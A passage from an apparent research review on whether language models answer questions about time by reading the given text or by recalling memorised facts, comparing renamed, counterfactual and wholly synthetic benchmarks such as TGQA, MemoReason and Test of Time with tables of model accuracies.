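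The drop in accuracy from the original passages to the altered ones still suggests that memory contributed to GPT-4's original scores. Accuracy doesn't show how often memory overrode the passage, so an evaluator would have to count how many of the wrong answers about FC Aftermath were "Barcelona". GPT-4 is also several years old, so its results are weak evidence of how often current models answer from a passage rather than from memory.

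### Renaming everything: TGQA

Changing a single answer leaves most of the real story in place. In *Large Language Models Can Learn Temporal Reasoning*, Xiong, Payani and colleagues (2024) renamed everything in the stories for their dataset, TGQA. They divided YAGO11k, a database of dated facts about real people and places, into small groups of connected facts. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, supplied a new name of the same type for each person, place or prize, so that Edmonton, for example, became Lancaster throughout the dataset. GPT-3.5 then turned each group into a short story, and a program wrote questions about it, such as which event started first or how long a marriage lasted.

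Xiong and colleagues changed the names in their stories to keep models from using facts learned in training. They did not test the same stories with real names, so their results don't measure how much the renaming affected scores. GPT-4's best score on the renamed stories was about 85%, so it could answer many questions without the real names.

Fatemi and colleagues have three objections to this method. A model might guess the original name from the surrounding facts. A replacement might be a real name that is not in YAGO11k, which makes the story false or absurd. And GPT-3.5 might make mistakes when it copies the facts into a story.

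Xiong and colleagues answer the last objection well. They asked GPT-3.5 for the date of every event in each story, had people check the ones it got wrong, and checked all the stories in the test set by hand. The other two objections are harder to answer, and TGQA's examples illustrate both.

One of the replacements, which changed Al Gore to Chris Evans, created a conflict with memory instead of removing one, because Chris Evans is also the name of a famous American actor. Gore was born in 1948 and the actor in 1981, so a story about "Chris Evans" in the 1970s could confuse a model that recalls the actor's age.

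In another example, "Molly Adams" and "Liam Thomas Dawson" are both born in Seattle in 1896 and marry in 1920. He wins prizes in 1946, 1947 and 1948, the marriage ends in 1957, and he dies in 1984. These dates fit Carl and Gerty Cori, biochemists who were born in Prague in 1896, married in 1920 and shared a Nobel Prize in 1947. Gerty died in 1957 and Carl in 1984. The renaming changed Prague to Seattle and the Nobel Prize to a "Champion Award", but it seems to have kept every date.

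### Replacements that break the passage

A passage usually refers to the same person in several ways, and a search for one exact name misses the others. Uddin and colleagues replaced names by exact match and acknowledge that this can cause inconsistencies, though they found few when they checked by hand. Automatic tools can also be inconsistent. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), a project that trains models on text without names, generally gives "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different placeholders. If a passage says that Barack Obama entered the Senate in 2005 and President Obama took office in 2009, a reader of the altered version can't tell that one person did both, and so can't answer which job he held first.

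Changing the answers may also make a passage contradict itself. For example, a passage might have Messi playing for FC Aftermath in 2010 but still describe his goals at the Camp Nou, Barcelona's stadium. A model that answers "Barcelona" may be relying on its memory, or it may be reasonably inferring the team from the unedited text.

An evaluator could in principle fix these problems by listing every name for a person before replacing any of them, then checking the edited passages by hand, but this takes a lot of work for Wikipedia articles. Starting from a list of facts, as Xiong and colleagues did, is easier because each person then has only one name.

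### Guessing the original

*Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (Greve and Sablica, 2025) gives a clear example of a text that remains recognisable without its names. The text comes from a January 2015 conference call about the results of AMD, the American chipmaker. With the names of the company and its executives removed, the opening still mentions a "Financial Analyst Day" on May 6 in New York. Greve and Sablica report that many language models can identify AMD from those details, although most human analysts would struggle to.

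Measured recognition rates depend on how thorough the editing is. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, asked GPT-4o-mini to identify companies from disguised transcripts of such calls. When a program replaced names, numbers and dates with placeholders, the model still named the right company 66.88% of the time. The rate was 9.04% with another method, which masked the names, tested whether a model could still recognise the company or the date, and rephrased the text if it could. Stronger models would probably recognise more companies.

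*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao et al., 2026) tested twelve anonymisation tools on invented texts about people, using realistic US demographic data. After anonymisation, an AI attacker could still identify 44% of the people when the original text stated their details in a standard form, and 69% when it stated them in an unusual form. Even the best tools left some people identifiable from indirect clues.

Questions about time are especially prone to this problem because dates help to identify a person, and an evaluator can't delete them without removing the evidence the model needs.

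One option is to move every date in a passage by the same amount, which preserves the order of events, the gaps between them and any overlaps. Xiong and colleagues did this for some of their training data, moving a story from 1921–1995 to 1931–2005. *SocietyBench* (2026), which tests forecasts about news events, shifts dates by up to 180 days and then has three other models try to identify the original event. A shift that small would barely disguise the Coris, whose story gives only years. A larger shift might disguise them, but it can put people in the wrong period, such as a soldier fighting in World War II in 1955. The gaps between the dates also stay the same, and a model may recognise the story from those alone.

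Greve and Sablica suggest swapping details between similar documents instead, so that AMD's analyst day might be moved to late March in Texas. In their tests, this made it much harder for GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify the company. But for a question about time, moving a date from May to March could change which event came first, so the evaluator would have to work out the correct answer again.

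Whichever method an evaluator uses, it makes sense to ask the tested model who or what each passage is about and to set aside the passages it recognises. This check doesn't catch every case, because a model might use a passage's resemblance to the original without being able to name the original.

### What disappears with the names

Renaming can also make a question harder for a model that isn't answering from memory. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company announcing 10,000 layoffs. That is bad news from a struggling retailer, but it may be good news from a profitable technology company that is cutting costs. Replacing the company and the number with placeholders makes the two announcements identical.

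They measured this loss with 2,488 transcripts from after GPT-4o-mini's training cutoff, so the model could not have known what happened next. The model scored how likely the rating agency S&P was to lower each company's credit rating within a year. A score one standard deviation higher went with a 6.1-point higher chance of a downgrade with the original text, 4.7 points with placeholders, and 4.9 points with the more thorough masking. When Wu and colleagues put the original and disguised scores in the same regression, the disguised scores added nothing.

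Keeping only the numbers and dates, or only the names of companies, people and groups, brought the figure back up to 5.8 points. Keeping only place names hardly helped (4.9 points). Wu and colleagues also asked the model to quote the evidence for its judgments. They attribute about 59% of the loss to the model judging the same evidence differently after the editing, and the rest to the model choosing different evidence or finding none.

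The effects are more extreme in some other tasks. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a question about solar eclipses that became impossible to answer after a tool replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with placeholders. In another question, removing the numbers led the model to the opposite conclusion. Renaming also sometimes raised scores by accident, so even improvements need careful interpretation.

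How much of this applies to questions about time depends on the question. If the prompt gives the start and end years of two events, a careful reader doesn't need their names. The downgrade forecasts, by contrast, depend on background knowledge about companies. When a passage leaves out dates, a name can help even a reader who has no memory of the specific event. For instance, a reader who knows that something was a war can guess that it lasted longer than a football match. TGQA replaces each name with another of the same type, which keeps much more of this information than replacing it with "Event A" does.

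The loss can also be small. In SocietyBench, restoring the real names and dates changed the calibration score (how well the forecast probabilities matched what happened) by only 1.0 point on average. Results also differ between models. On 400 MemoReason questions whose answers stayed the same after the changes, Tighidet and colleagues found that changing only the names lowered one model's score by 3.78 points, while changing only the numbers and dates lowered another model's score by 4.45.

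An evaluator can estimate how much renaming itself lowers accuracy by applying the same edits to events from after the model's cutoff. Wu and colleagues did this for their forecasts and found that the original text's advantage was no larger for calls from before the cutoff than for later ones, which suggests that memory contributed little to the advantage. The same comparison would work for questions about time. If renaming lowered a model's accuracy by nine points on older events and by six on events from after the cutoff, only about three of the nine points would suggest memory. This comparison requires that the recent events be as easy to order as the older ones and that the prompt include their dates.

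## Matched pairs of real and invented passages

The gap between a model's scores on real and invented passages measures how much memory helps it only if the two sets are equally hard. An evaluator can match their difficulty by rewriting each real passage as an invented one with the same structure and asking the same question about both.

### Why both sides need the same question

*CofCA* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared separate sets of real and invented questions instead of pairing them this way. The 900 real questions came from three existing tests based on Wikipedia. To make the invented set, Wu and colleagues replaced the names and other key words in 300 Wikipedia passages, reworded the passages by translating them into Chinese and back, and had a language model write 900 new questions. GPT-4's answers exactly matched the expected ones on 69.9% of questions from HotpotQA, one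 of the real tests, but on 53.1% of the new questions that needed two steps. Wu and colleagues suspect that contamination inflated the scores on the real tests.

Tighidet and colleagues object that the new questions may have been harder, which could explain the whole gap. They add that a wrong answer to an invented question in CofCA has no real counterpart, so nobody can check whether the model gave a remembered answer.

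CofCA partly answers the objection with a smaller experiment that scores the models on 300 other HotpotQA passages at each stage of editing. GPT-4's score fell from 71.35% to 65.62% after key words were replaced, and to 63.49% after the passages were then reworded. The total drop was 7.9 points, against 16.8 in the main comparison, so the difference between the question sets probably accounts for about half of the original gap.

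### How MemoReason builds a pair

MemoReason, which Tighidet and colleagues published in September 2026, starts from the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects such as Toyota and the Apollo program. Each introduction has 12 questions, one for every combination of four question types and three answer types. A question may ask for a fact the passage states, arithmetic, reasoning about time, or some other inference. The answer may change when the passage's details change, stay the same, or be missing from the passage, in which case the model should reply that the answer cannot be determined.

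The team marked every name, date and number in a passage so that all mentions of one thing change together, including linked forms such as a country and its adjective. They then wrote rules for each passage that any replacement has to obey:

- Dates and numbers stay in their original order.
- Totals still add up, so deaths plus injuries equal casualties.
- If the text says that something happened a year later, the new dates are also a year apart.
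- New values stay fairly close to the old ones, so nobody lives to 800.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the markings, rules and questions, and 15 people corrected them over about 200 hours. Almost half of the question-answer pairs needed changes.

Claude Opus 4.6 also invented the new names, which had to be pronounceable and not already belong to a real person or thing. Its instructions ruled out ordinary first names and surnames, and the team searched Wikipedia and the web for each candidate. A program chose new dates and numbers that satisfied the rules. Annotators also softened descriptions that would reveal the subject, such as "the greatest sprinter". Each passage has ten fictitious versions, so there are 12,000 fictitious questions and 1,200 real ones.

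In one fictitious version, Velanthor is liberated in 1938 and Tarvien Molquesp forms the Sovereign Pact Stability Council in 1949. The question asks how many years passed between the two events, and the answer is 11. The wording closely follows Wikipedia's introduction to France, where liberation came in 1944 and Charles de Gaulle founded the Fifth Republic in 1958, so the real answer would be 14.

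### Results on questions about time

Tighidet and colleagues tested nine models, telling them to use only the document and to reply with a single line. The familiarity gap is a model's accuracy on the real passages minus its accuracy on the fictitious versions. The table covers the questions about time whose answers change, one per passage. The accuracies are calculated from the published gaps and counts of wrong answers.

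| Model | Real | Fictitious | Familiarity gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 91.3% | 6.7 (3.1 to 10.8) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.0% | 90.6% | 7.4 (4.0 to 11.3) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.0% | 90.2% | 4.8 (0.6 to 9.3) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.0% | 86.6% | 4.4 (0.0 to 9.2) |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.0% | 81.4% | 4.6 (−1.0 to 10.3) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 84.0% | 81.4% | 2.6 (−2.9 to 8.3) |
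| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 82.0% | 66.4% | 15.6 (7.8 to 23.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.0% | 72.9% | 4.1 (−1.4 to 9.7) |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 47.0% | 43.3% | 3.7 (−4.1 to 11.5) |

All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions, and for five of them the drop was statistically significant (Qwen3.5-27B only just). The other four may be affected too, because the intervals are wide with 100 questions, and Gemma's gap, though not significant, is larger than Qwen3.5-27B's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 6.7 points, which more than quadrupled its error rate, from 2% to 8.7%. None of the nine is among today's strongest models, so current gaps may differ.

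The models also lost accuracy when they only had to find a stated fact. GPT-OSS-120B lost 7.8 points on those questions, GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 and Qwen3.5-27B lost 5.0, slightly more than they lost on questions about time. The gap is therefore poor evidence that these three models are weak at temporal reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OLMo-3-7B-Think lost more on questions about time than on finding facts (6.7 points against 3.1, and 15.6 against 9.3). Most models had their largest losses, 7.4 to 15.7 points, on the inference questions that involve neither time nor arithmetic.

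### Questions whose answers stay the same

Some answers stay the same when every name, date and number is replaced. For example, the answer to a yes/no question about whether one event came before another does not change, because the replacement rules preserve the order of dates. On questions about time whose answers stayed the same, only the scores of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct (down 11.1 points) and GPT-OSS-20B (down 9.7) fell significantly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 0.4 points, and two models improved slightly.

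MemoReason never reverses the order of events, so a model that recognised Velanthor as France could answer a before-or-after question correctly from memory. Questions whose answers change, such as the one about the 11 years, are a better test of whether a model reads the dates in the passage.

### Mixing real and invented details

Tighidet and colleagues also tested passages in which they replaced only a random share of the details, from 10% to 90%. A half-changed passage might keep de Gaulle's name but give 1949 as the year he founded the republic. If models struggle with such conflicts, their accuracy should be lowest somewhere in the middle of that range and recover when every detail is invented.

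Accuracy reached a low point at 50% to 80% replacement for six of the seven models in this experiment, but then recovered by only 0.42 to 0.87 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had lost 3.8 points at 80% replacement and regained 0.4 once everything was invented. Tighidet and colleagues do not claim that these recoveries are statistically significant. Most of the loss comes from making the passage unfamiliar. Conflicting details add little to it on average, at least when they are random.

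### More reasoning does not close the gap

If the gap came from careless reading, a model that worked longer on each question should narrow it. GPT-OSS-20B has a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much it works through a problem before answering. Over all question types, it scored as follows:

| Reasoning effort | Real | Fictitious | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75% | 87.65% | 3.10 |
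| Medium | 94.25% | 89.90% | 4.35 |
| High | 92.67% | 88.31% | 4.36 |

Accuracy rose at medium effort on both kinds of passage, then fell partway back at high effort. The gap between real and invented passages did not differ significantly across the three effort levels, so the data fit a constant gap as well as a slightly growing one. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which writes out its reasoning, beat OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which doesn't, by 15.0 points on reasoning questions about real passages and 12.6 points on those about invented ones. Reasoning made these models more accurate without making them less dependent on familiar material.

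### Did the models copy the real answer?

Tighidet and colleagues tested whether models skip the reasoning and give a stored answer. Their measure, the shortcut rate, is meant to capture how often a wrong answer on a fictitious version repeats the correct answer for the original, which would be "14" in the Velanthor example. On questions about time, the rate ranged from 0.4% for Qwen3.5-27B to 3.9% for GPT-OSS-20B, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1.4%. They conclude that direct copying is not the main way models fail.

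That conclusion doesn't follow from these rates alone. Even a model that relies heavily on stored answers needs a cue to retrieve them, and the fictitious versions remove the names. A question about Velanthor is unlikely to lead it to 14. So the shortcut rate should be low whether or not the model answers questions about France from memory.

An appendix contains a better test. It keeps the real names and changes only the dates and numbers, so a model can easily recall the original facts, and they are now wrong. Four models took part. Their shortcut rates over all reasoning questions were 1.95% to 3.22%, compared with 0.98% to 2.53% with everything invented. The rate rose for all four, but by no more than one percentage point. (For the passages with a random mixture of details, the team reports accuracy but no shortcut rates.)

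However, the published rates probably understate copying. For the test with real names, Tighidet and colleagues calculate the rate separately for each question, count a question without wrong answers as zero, and then average over all questions. The main results appear to use the same method. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, has a rate of 1.0% on stated facts with 41 wrong answers, but even one copied answer out of 41 would be 2.4%.

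With 100 questions, a model that wrongly repeated the real answer on all ten versions of one question would add one percentage point to its average. Claude's 1.4% on questions about time could therefore mean anywhere from 2 to 14 copied answers out of 87 wrong ones. For GPT-OSS-20B, the range is 4 to 39 out of 98. The upper ends are extreme cases, and even there most wrong answers are not copies. But copying could be several times more common than these rates.

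The shortcut rate also misses errors caused by partial recall. Suppose a passage keeps the name of France but moves liberation to 1938 and the Fifth Republic to 1949. A model that reads 1938 correctly but recalls 1958 will answer 20 years. The shortcut rate doesn't count this error because the real answer is 14. Questions about durations and order are especially prone to such errors because they combine at least two dates.

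The numbers of wrong answers suggest that something like this may happen. The next table gives accuracy on the same questions about time, assuming that the test with real names also used ten versions per question:

| Model | Real passage | Real names, new dates and numbers | Everything invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 93.0% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 84.0% | 69.7% | 81.4% |
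| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 82.0% | 70.2% | 66.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 47.0% | 45.3% | 43.3% |

Qwen3.5-35B did much worse with real names and new dates than with everything invented, as one would expect if its memory interfered with its reading. But its shortcut rate with real names and new dates was only 1.25%, so most of its wrong answers were not the real one. Partial recall would explain these errors, but so would inconsistent passages, since a name that contains a year, such as a tournament's, might no longer match the new dates.

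### What a small gap can hide

The shortcut rate covers only wrong answers. On a real passage, memory and text agree, so a correct answer could come from either. The familiarity gap doesn't show which, because it reflects memory only on questions the model would otherwise have gotten wrong.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 91.3% of the fictitious questions about time correctly, so it can evidently work from a passage. Even if it remembered the answer to every real question, memory could have added at most 8.7 points. The better a model reads, the lower this limit is, whatever the model does with real passages. The observed gap between real and fictitious questions was 6.7 points. It would be the same whether Claude read every real passage and fell back on memory only when it got stuck, or ignored the passages about France and Toyota and answered from memory with 98% accuracy.

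Asking the real questions without the passage would narrow this down. If Claude then got 30% right, it could not have answered nearly everything from memory. Tighidet and colleagues don't report this test. Their closest one uses questions whose answers are missing from the passage. A model that fills gaps from memory should give more unsupported answers on real passages than on fictitious ones. On questions about time, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct did 6.5 points better on the fictitious versions and OLMo-3-7B-Think did 10.8 points worse, while most of the other models barely changed. This is weak evidence against heavy use of memory, because the prompt forbids outside knowledge and the models may never have learned the missing facts.

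### Rival explanations of the gap

Tighidet and colleagues leave open what causes the gap. The models may be recalling the answers, familiar names may be easier to process, or knowledge about the world may help a model understand the passage without supplying the answer.

**Recall.** The test with real names favours this explanation for two of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 5.0 of its 6.7 points, and OLMo-3-7B-Think 11.8 of its 15.6, while every real name was still in place. What had changed was whether the remembered dates were true. (New dates could also be harder to read for some other reason, but it is hard to see why 1949 should be harder than 1958.)

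In an appendix, Tighidet and colleagues test a further prediction of the recall explanation, that passages about frequently mentioned names should have larger gaps. They counted how often the names in each passage occur in OLMo-3-7B-Think's training data and found no clear relationship (correlation −0.10, interval −0.25 to 0.03). The test is weak because all 100 subjects are famous, so the model may have seen even the rarest of them often enough for recall, and because a name's frequency doesn't show how often the relevant date appeared beside it.

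**Familiar names.** Models might do worse on invented passages because names like "Tarvien Molquesp" are rare strings of letters, which could make it harder to keep track of who is who. The test that replaced only the names gives this some support, because the fall was significant for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, though not for Qwen3.5-35B or OLMo-3-7B-Think. In *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), which tests whether models recognize mock politeness, renaming the characters lowered four models' scores by 3.5 to 9.7 points on average. But *STAGE* (2026) asked 5,010 questions about 151 screenplays with original and changed names, and its four models' losses were too small to distinguish from zero.

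Familiarity with a name can even hurt reasoning. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) reports that the more often a name appeared in a model's training data, the worse the model was at drawing new inferences involving it. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, found something similar with another set of matched pairs. They generated two versions of a network of linked articles from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One has real names, and in the other Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and every date moves by 39 years. They also told a model that each invented article had a real original, asked it to guess which, and dropped the articles it identified, a check with no equivalent in MemoReason.

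The questions in SynthWorlds link facts from two to four articles, and only some concern dates. When the prompt contained the necessary articles along with some irrelevant ones, all four models scored higher on the invented version:

| Model | Real names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.1 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.4 | 80.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.6 | 82.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 66.4 | 76.7 |

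Both GPT-OSS models were also tested in MemoReason, where they did better on the real passages. Gu and colleagues suggest that in their own test, memory distracted the models from the text. Their scoring may also have lowered the results on real passages. It counts the words shared by the model's answer and the expected one, so a model that writes "USA" for "United States" loses credit, whereas an invented country has only one name. MemoReason avoids this by having a second model judge whether the two answers mean the same thing.

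The kind of invented name may matter too. Caleb Ardent is made of ordinary English words, while MemoReason's instructions exclude anything that resembles an existing name. *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (Yan, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) used replacements ranging from common names to arbitrary strings, a design that could separate the effects of these two kinds of name. If MemoReason's gap shrank when its passages used common names, the odd spelling of its invented names would be part of the cause.

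SynthWorlds does show a large advantage for real names when the prompt lacks the necessary text. Without any articles, GPT-5-mini scored 21.6 on the real version and 0.2 on the invented one. When a search system picked the articles, the scores were 49.8 and 24.4. Part of that gap arose because the search found fewer of the right articles for invented names. The model could also make up for a missing article from memory, but only in the real version.

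**World knowledge.** The passage about Velanthor says that an earlier commonwealth ended during the "Telvoran Conflict", without giving a date. The original names the Algerian War, so a reader who knows that it took place in the 1950s and early 1960s can place the event correctly. Someone reading about Velanthor has to rely on the order of the sentences. The large losses on inference questions fit this explanation, because those questions depend most on understanding how people and institutions relate. But none of the appendices tests it directly, and it is hard to separate from recall, since the date of the Algerian War is itself a remembered fact. For questions about time, the difference is whether memory supplies one of the dates in the calculation or only helps the model understand the passage.

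## Questions about wholly invented events

Every matched pair is based on a real passage, which a model may recognise. An evaluator can rule that out by inventing the events. If a program has just generated them, no training text contains their dates or order, so a model can get both only from the prompt.

### From a random graph to a question

Fatemi and colleagues built half of their Test of Time benchmark this way, because they distrusted both real names (as in their Chelsea example) and renamed datasets such as TGQA. A program makes each question in four steps:

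1. It draws a random graph, which is a set of 5 to 30 points with lines between some of them.
2. It labels each point as an entity, such as E69, and gives each line up to three relations, such as R17.
3. It picks a start year and an end year for each relation and writes the result as a sentence.
4. It turns one or more of these facts into a question, drawing new graphs until it finds one that suits the question type.

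Five facts in this format might read:

- E7 was the R17 of E69 from 1931 to 1940.
- E12 was the R20 of E41 from 1928 to 1936.
- E12 was the R17 of E69 from 1940 to 1952.
- E69 was the R17 of E7 from 1950 to 1958.
- E30 was the R17 of E69 from 1925 to 1931.

Suppose the question is which entity was the R17 of E69 when E12 started being the R20 of E41. The second fact puts that start in 1928. E7, E12 and E30 were each the R17 of E69 at some point, but only E30's period includes 1928, so the answer is E30. The fourth fact is a trap, because it makes E69 the R17 of E7 and not the other way round. (Mistakes of this kind are easy to make. In the example that Fatemi and colleagues print, the facts make E23 the R21 of E32, but the question seems to have the two swapped.)

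Knowledge of history doesn't help here. R17 could be a job, a marriage or a loan, so a model can't even guess how long it usually lasts.

Test of Time has eight types of question. The table applies each type to the five facts above and gives GPT-4o's accuracy on that type. GPT-4o was the best of the five models that Fatemi and colleagues tested in summer 2024.

| Type | Example | Answer | GPT-4o |
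|---|---|---|---|
| Start or end date | When did E12 start being the R20 of E41? | 1928 | 96.9% |
| Duration | For how many years was E12 the R17 of E69? | 12 | 88.9% |
| During another event | Which entity was the R17 of E69 when E12 started being the R20 of E41? | E30 | 75.7% |
| First or last | Which entity was the first R17 of E69? | E30 | 73.7% |
| At a given time | Which entity was the R17 of E69 in 1935? | E7 | 71.4% |
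| Before or after | Which entity was the R17 of E69 immediately before E12? | E7 | 64.0% |
| Count | How many entities were the R17 of E69 between 1933 and 1945? | 2 | 63.7% |
| Timeline | Which entities were the R17 of E69, in order? | E30, E7, E12 | 38.6% |

GPT-4o could nearly always find a date that a fact stated outright. It did worst when it had to collect several facts and sort them, partly because it left entities out. On average, its timelines contained 74% of the entities that belonged in them, and only 51% when the graph was complete, with a line between every two points. A timeline that omits even one entity counts as wrong, even if the rest are in the right order.

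### Longer lists, lower scores

Fatemi and colleagues used seven kinds of graph, and the scores varied enormously between them. GPT-4 got 40.25% of questions right on complete graphs and 92% on anonymised extracts from Wikidata, each of which consists of one real entity and the things linked to it, with labels in place of the names. They present this as an effect of the graphs' structure. The average number of facts in the prompt suggests a simpler reading:

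| Graph | Facts per prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymised Wikidata extract | 25 | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Star (every line runs to one point) | 34 | 80.3% | 81.8% |
| Scale-free (a few points have most of the lines) | 53 | 75.3% | 86.0% |
| Barabási–Albert (similar, but denser) | 144 | 63.3% | 72.0% |
| Erdős–Rényi (lines placed at random) | 316 | 48.8% | 62.3% |
| Stochastic block model (points fall into groups) | 368 | 50.8% | 61.8% |
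| Complete | 620 | 40.3% | 51.0% |

The models almost always did worse when the prompt contained more facts. Fatemi and colleagues cite two exceptions as evidence that the graph's structure also matters. The five models averaged about one point higher on block-model graphs than on Erdős–Rényi graphs, despite the longer prompts, and GPT-4o scored about four points higher on scale-free graphs than on star graphs. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The 400 questions for each kind of graph are 80 questions, each asked with the facts in five different orders, so the standard error of a score near 50% is between 2.5 and 5.6 points.

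The Wikidata extracts are also the only part of the benchmark based on real facts. A model could in principle recognise a career from its dates, although this seems unlikely with both the names and the relations hidden. Real careers may also be easier to follow than random ones, because one job tends to start when another ends. Neither possibility is needed to explain a high score on 25 facts.

The order of the facts also affected accuracy. The five models averaged 58.8% when the facts were shuffled and 72.0% when Fatemi and colleagues grouped them by the entity that came last in the sentence (E69 in "E7 was the R17 of E69") and sorted each group by start year. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, went from 45.7% to 73.6%. Memory can't have contributed to these gains, since the questions and facts were the same and a program had invented nearly all of them. So an evaluator who compares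 well-ordered real passages with a shuffled list of invented facts could see a gap of more than ten points that is unrelated to memory.

### Packages, trucks and planes

Uddin and colleagues took the events for UnSeenTimeQA from a standard problem in computer planning, in which trucks and planes carry packages between cities. They generated ten valid plans of 25 to 33 steps, such as loading a package or flying a plane, and gave each step a random duration. A program tracks every package, so it can give the right answer to any question about where a package is at a given time.

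Some questions change the plan. One of the published examples asks where package p2 would be at 11:42 am if the loading of package p5 into plane a0 began 40 minutes late. The rules in the prompt state that a delay pushes back everything after it. The relevant steps take place at an airport called l1_0:

| Step | Planned | With the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Load p5 into a0 | 9:06 to 9:46 | 9:46 to 10:26 |
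| Load p2 into a0 | 9:51 to 10:50 | 10:31 to 11:30 |
| Load p0 into a0 | 10:56 to 11:19 | 11:36 to 11:59 |
| Fly a0 to the next city | 11:24 to 12:09 | 12:04 to 12:49 |

At 11:42, p2 is on board and the crew is still loading p0, so the plane hasn't left. The answer key lists both the airport and the plane. Without the delay, the plane would have been in the air, and the only correct answer would have been the plane, "a0". If the grading accepts either answer, as seems likely from the rules, a model that overlooked the delay and answered "a0" still got the point. Scores on this type of question may therefore be a little too high.

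The benchmark has four levels of difficulty, which differ in what the prompt reveals about each step:

- Easy: loading p5 starts at 9:06 and ends at 9:46.
- Medium: loading p5 starts at 9:06 and takes 40 minutes.
- Hard (serial): loading p5 takes 40 minutes, and the steps happen one after another.
- Hard (parallel): loading p5 takes 40 minutes, and some steps happen at the same time.

At the hard levels, a model has to build the timetable itself. The three packages in the example take 40, 59 and 23 minutes to load. Loading them one after another takes 122 minutes, ignoring the short gaps between steps. If the crew loads them all at once, the plane is ready after 59 minutes, when the slowest package is loaded.

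Uddin and colleagues tested five models, asking each to write out its reasoning. The scores below are averages over three types of question: where a package is at a given time, where it is some hours before or after a given time, and where it would be after a change of plan.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard (serial) | Hard (parallel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 92.9% | 49.8% | 42.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92.6% | 89.9% | 38.4% | 39.7% |
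| Gemma-2-27B | 66.9% | 63.7% | 15.1% | 13.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.4% | 61.0% | 18.3% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.6% | 51.9% | 22.9% | 22.0% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 93.3% | 84.4% |

(The figures for people come from three reviewers and only 15 questions per level, so they are rough.)

GPT-4o's score fell 43 points between the medium level and the first hard one. The packages were invented at both levels, so memory doesn't explain the drop. The hard questions required GPT-4o to keep a running total through 6 to 20 steps, where one mistake makes the answer wrong. A model that handles each step correctly 95% of the time gets through 13 steps without a mistake only about half the time (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51), which is roughly GPT-4o's score. Its errors are consistent with this explanation. In a sample of errors on the serial questions, GPT-4o had skipped a relevant step in 60% of cases. On the parallel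 questions, 70% of the errors came from treating simultaneous steps as sequential.

### How newer models do

All of these scores are now out of date. The second half of Test of Time covers date arithmetic, with questions such as whether E42, discovered on 14 April 52 BC, or E11, discovered on 5 October 530 BC, came first. (E11 did, because years BC count down.) GPT-4o answered 66.6% of these questions correctly in 2024. In *BeDiscovER*, Li and Carenini (2025) gave the arithmetic half to models trained to reason before answering, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They report improvements of 30 to 50% over earlier models and models without such training. They left out the half built from random graphs, but there is little reason to think that the strongest models of late 2026 would still miss half the questions about 600 invented facts or miscount a dozen loading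 times.

Stories are harder for models than lists. For *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 stories, most set in Bangladesh, with 8 to 78 events each. Only 22 of the stories mention a year or a day of the month, so a reader has to place most events relative to one another. Five models had to state which of Allen's thirteen relations holds between each pair of events in a story and return the answers as a grid of symbols.

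The best of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, correctly labelled 45.2% of the pairs, while always answering "before" would have scored 60.7%. Most of the shortfall came from the grid, so the score understates how well the model followed the unfamiliar story. The scoring program discarded any row with too many or too few symbols. This removed 18% of the model's rows, which were usually off by just one symbol. Where the model gave a usable answer, it was right 75.3% of the time, against 59.4% for always answering "before" on the same pairs. When Sakhawat and colleagues recovered what they could from the broken rows, the model's overall accuracy rose to about the level of always answering "before".

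Some of the difficulty was real. On usable answers, the model's accuracy fell from 82.3% in stories with 8 to 15 events to 68.6% in stories with more than 40, and all the models did worst on flashbacks, where the later event comes first in the text. They also almost never recognised partial overlaps. (None of the five is its developer's strongest model, so these results probably understate what current AI can do.)

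### Why the scores cannot be subtracted

A right answer about E69 is good evidence of inference, but the same model may still answer from memory when someone asks which of two famous wars came first. It is tempting to estimate the role of memory by taking a model's score on real events and subtracting its score on invented ones. Uddin and colleagues come close to doing this when they conclude that models do worse overall on their invented questions than on questions about real facts. With the original passages in the prompt, GPT-4 had averaged 70% on the seven sets of questions about real people and their jobs. The result of the subtraction depends on which invented questions one picks:

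| GPT-4o's score on invented questions | Real minus invented | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Easy level: 93.7% | −24 points | Familiar facts do harm |
| Average of the four levels: 69.8% | 0 points | Memory makes no difference |
| Hard (parallel) level: 42.9% | +27 points | Memory helps a great deal |

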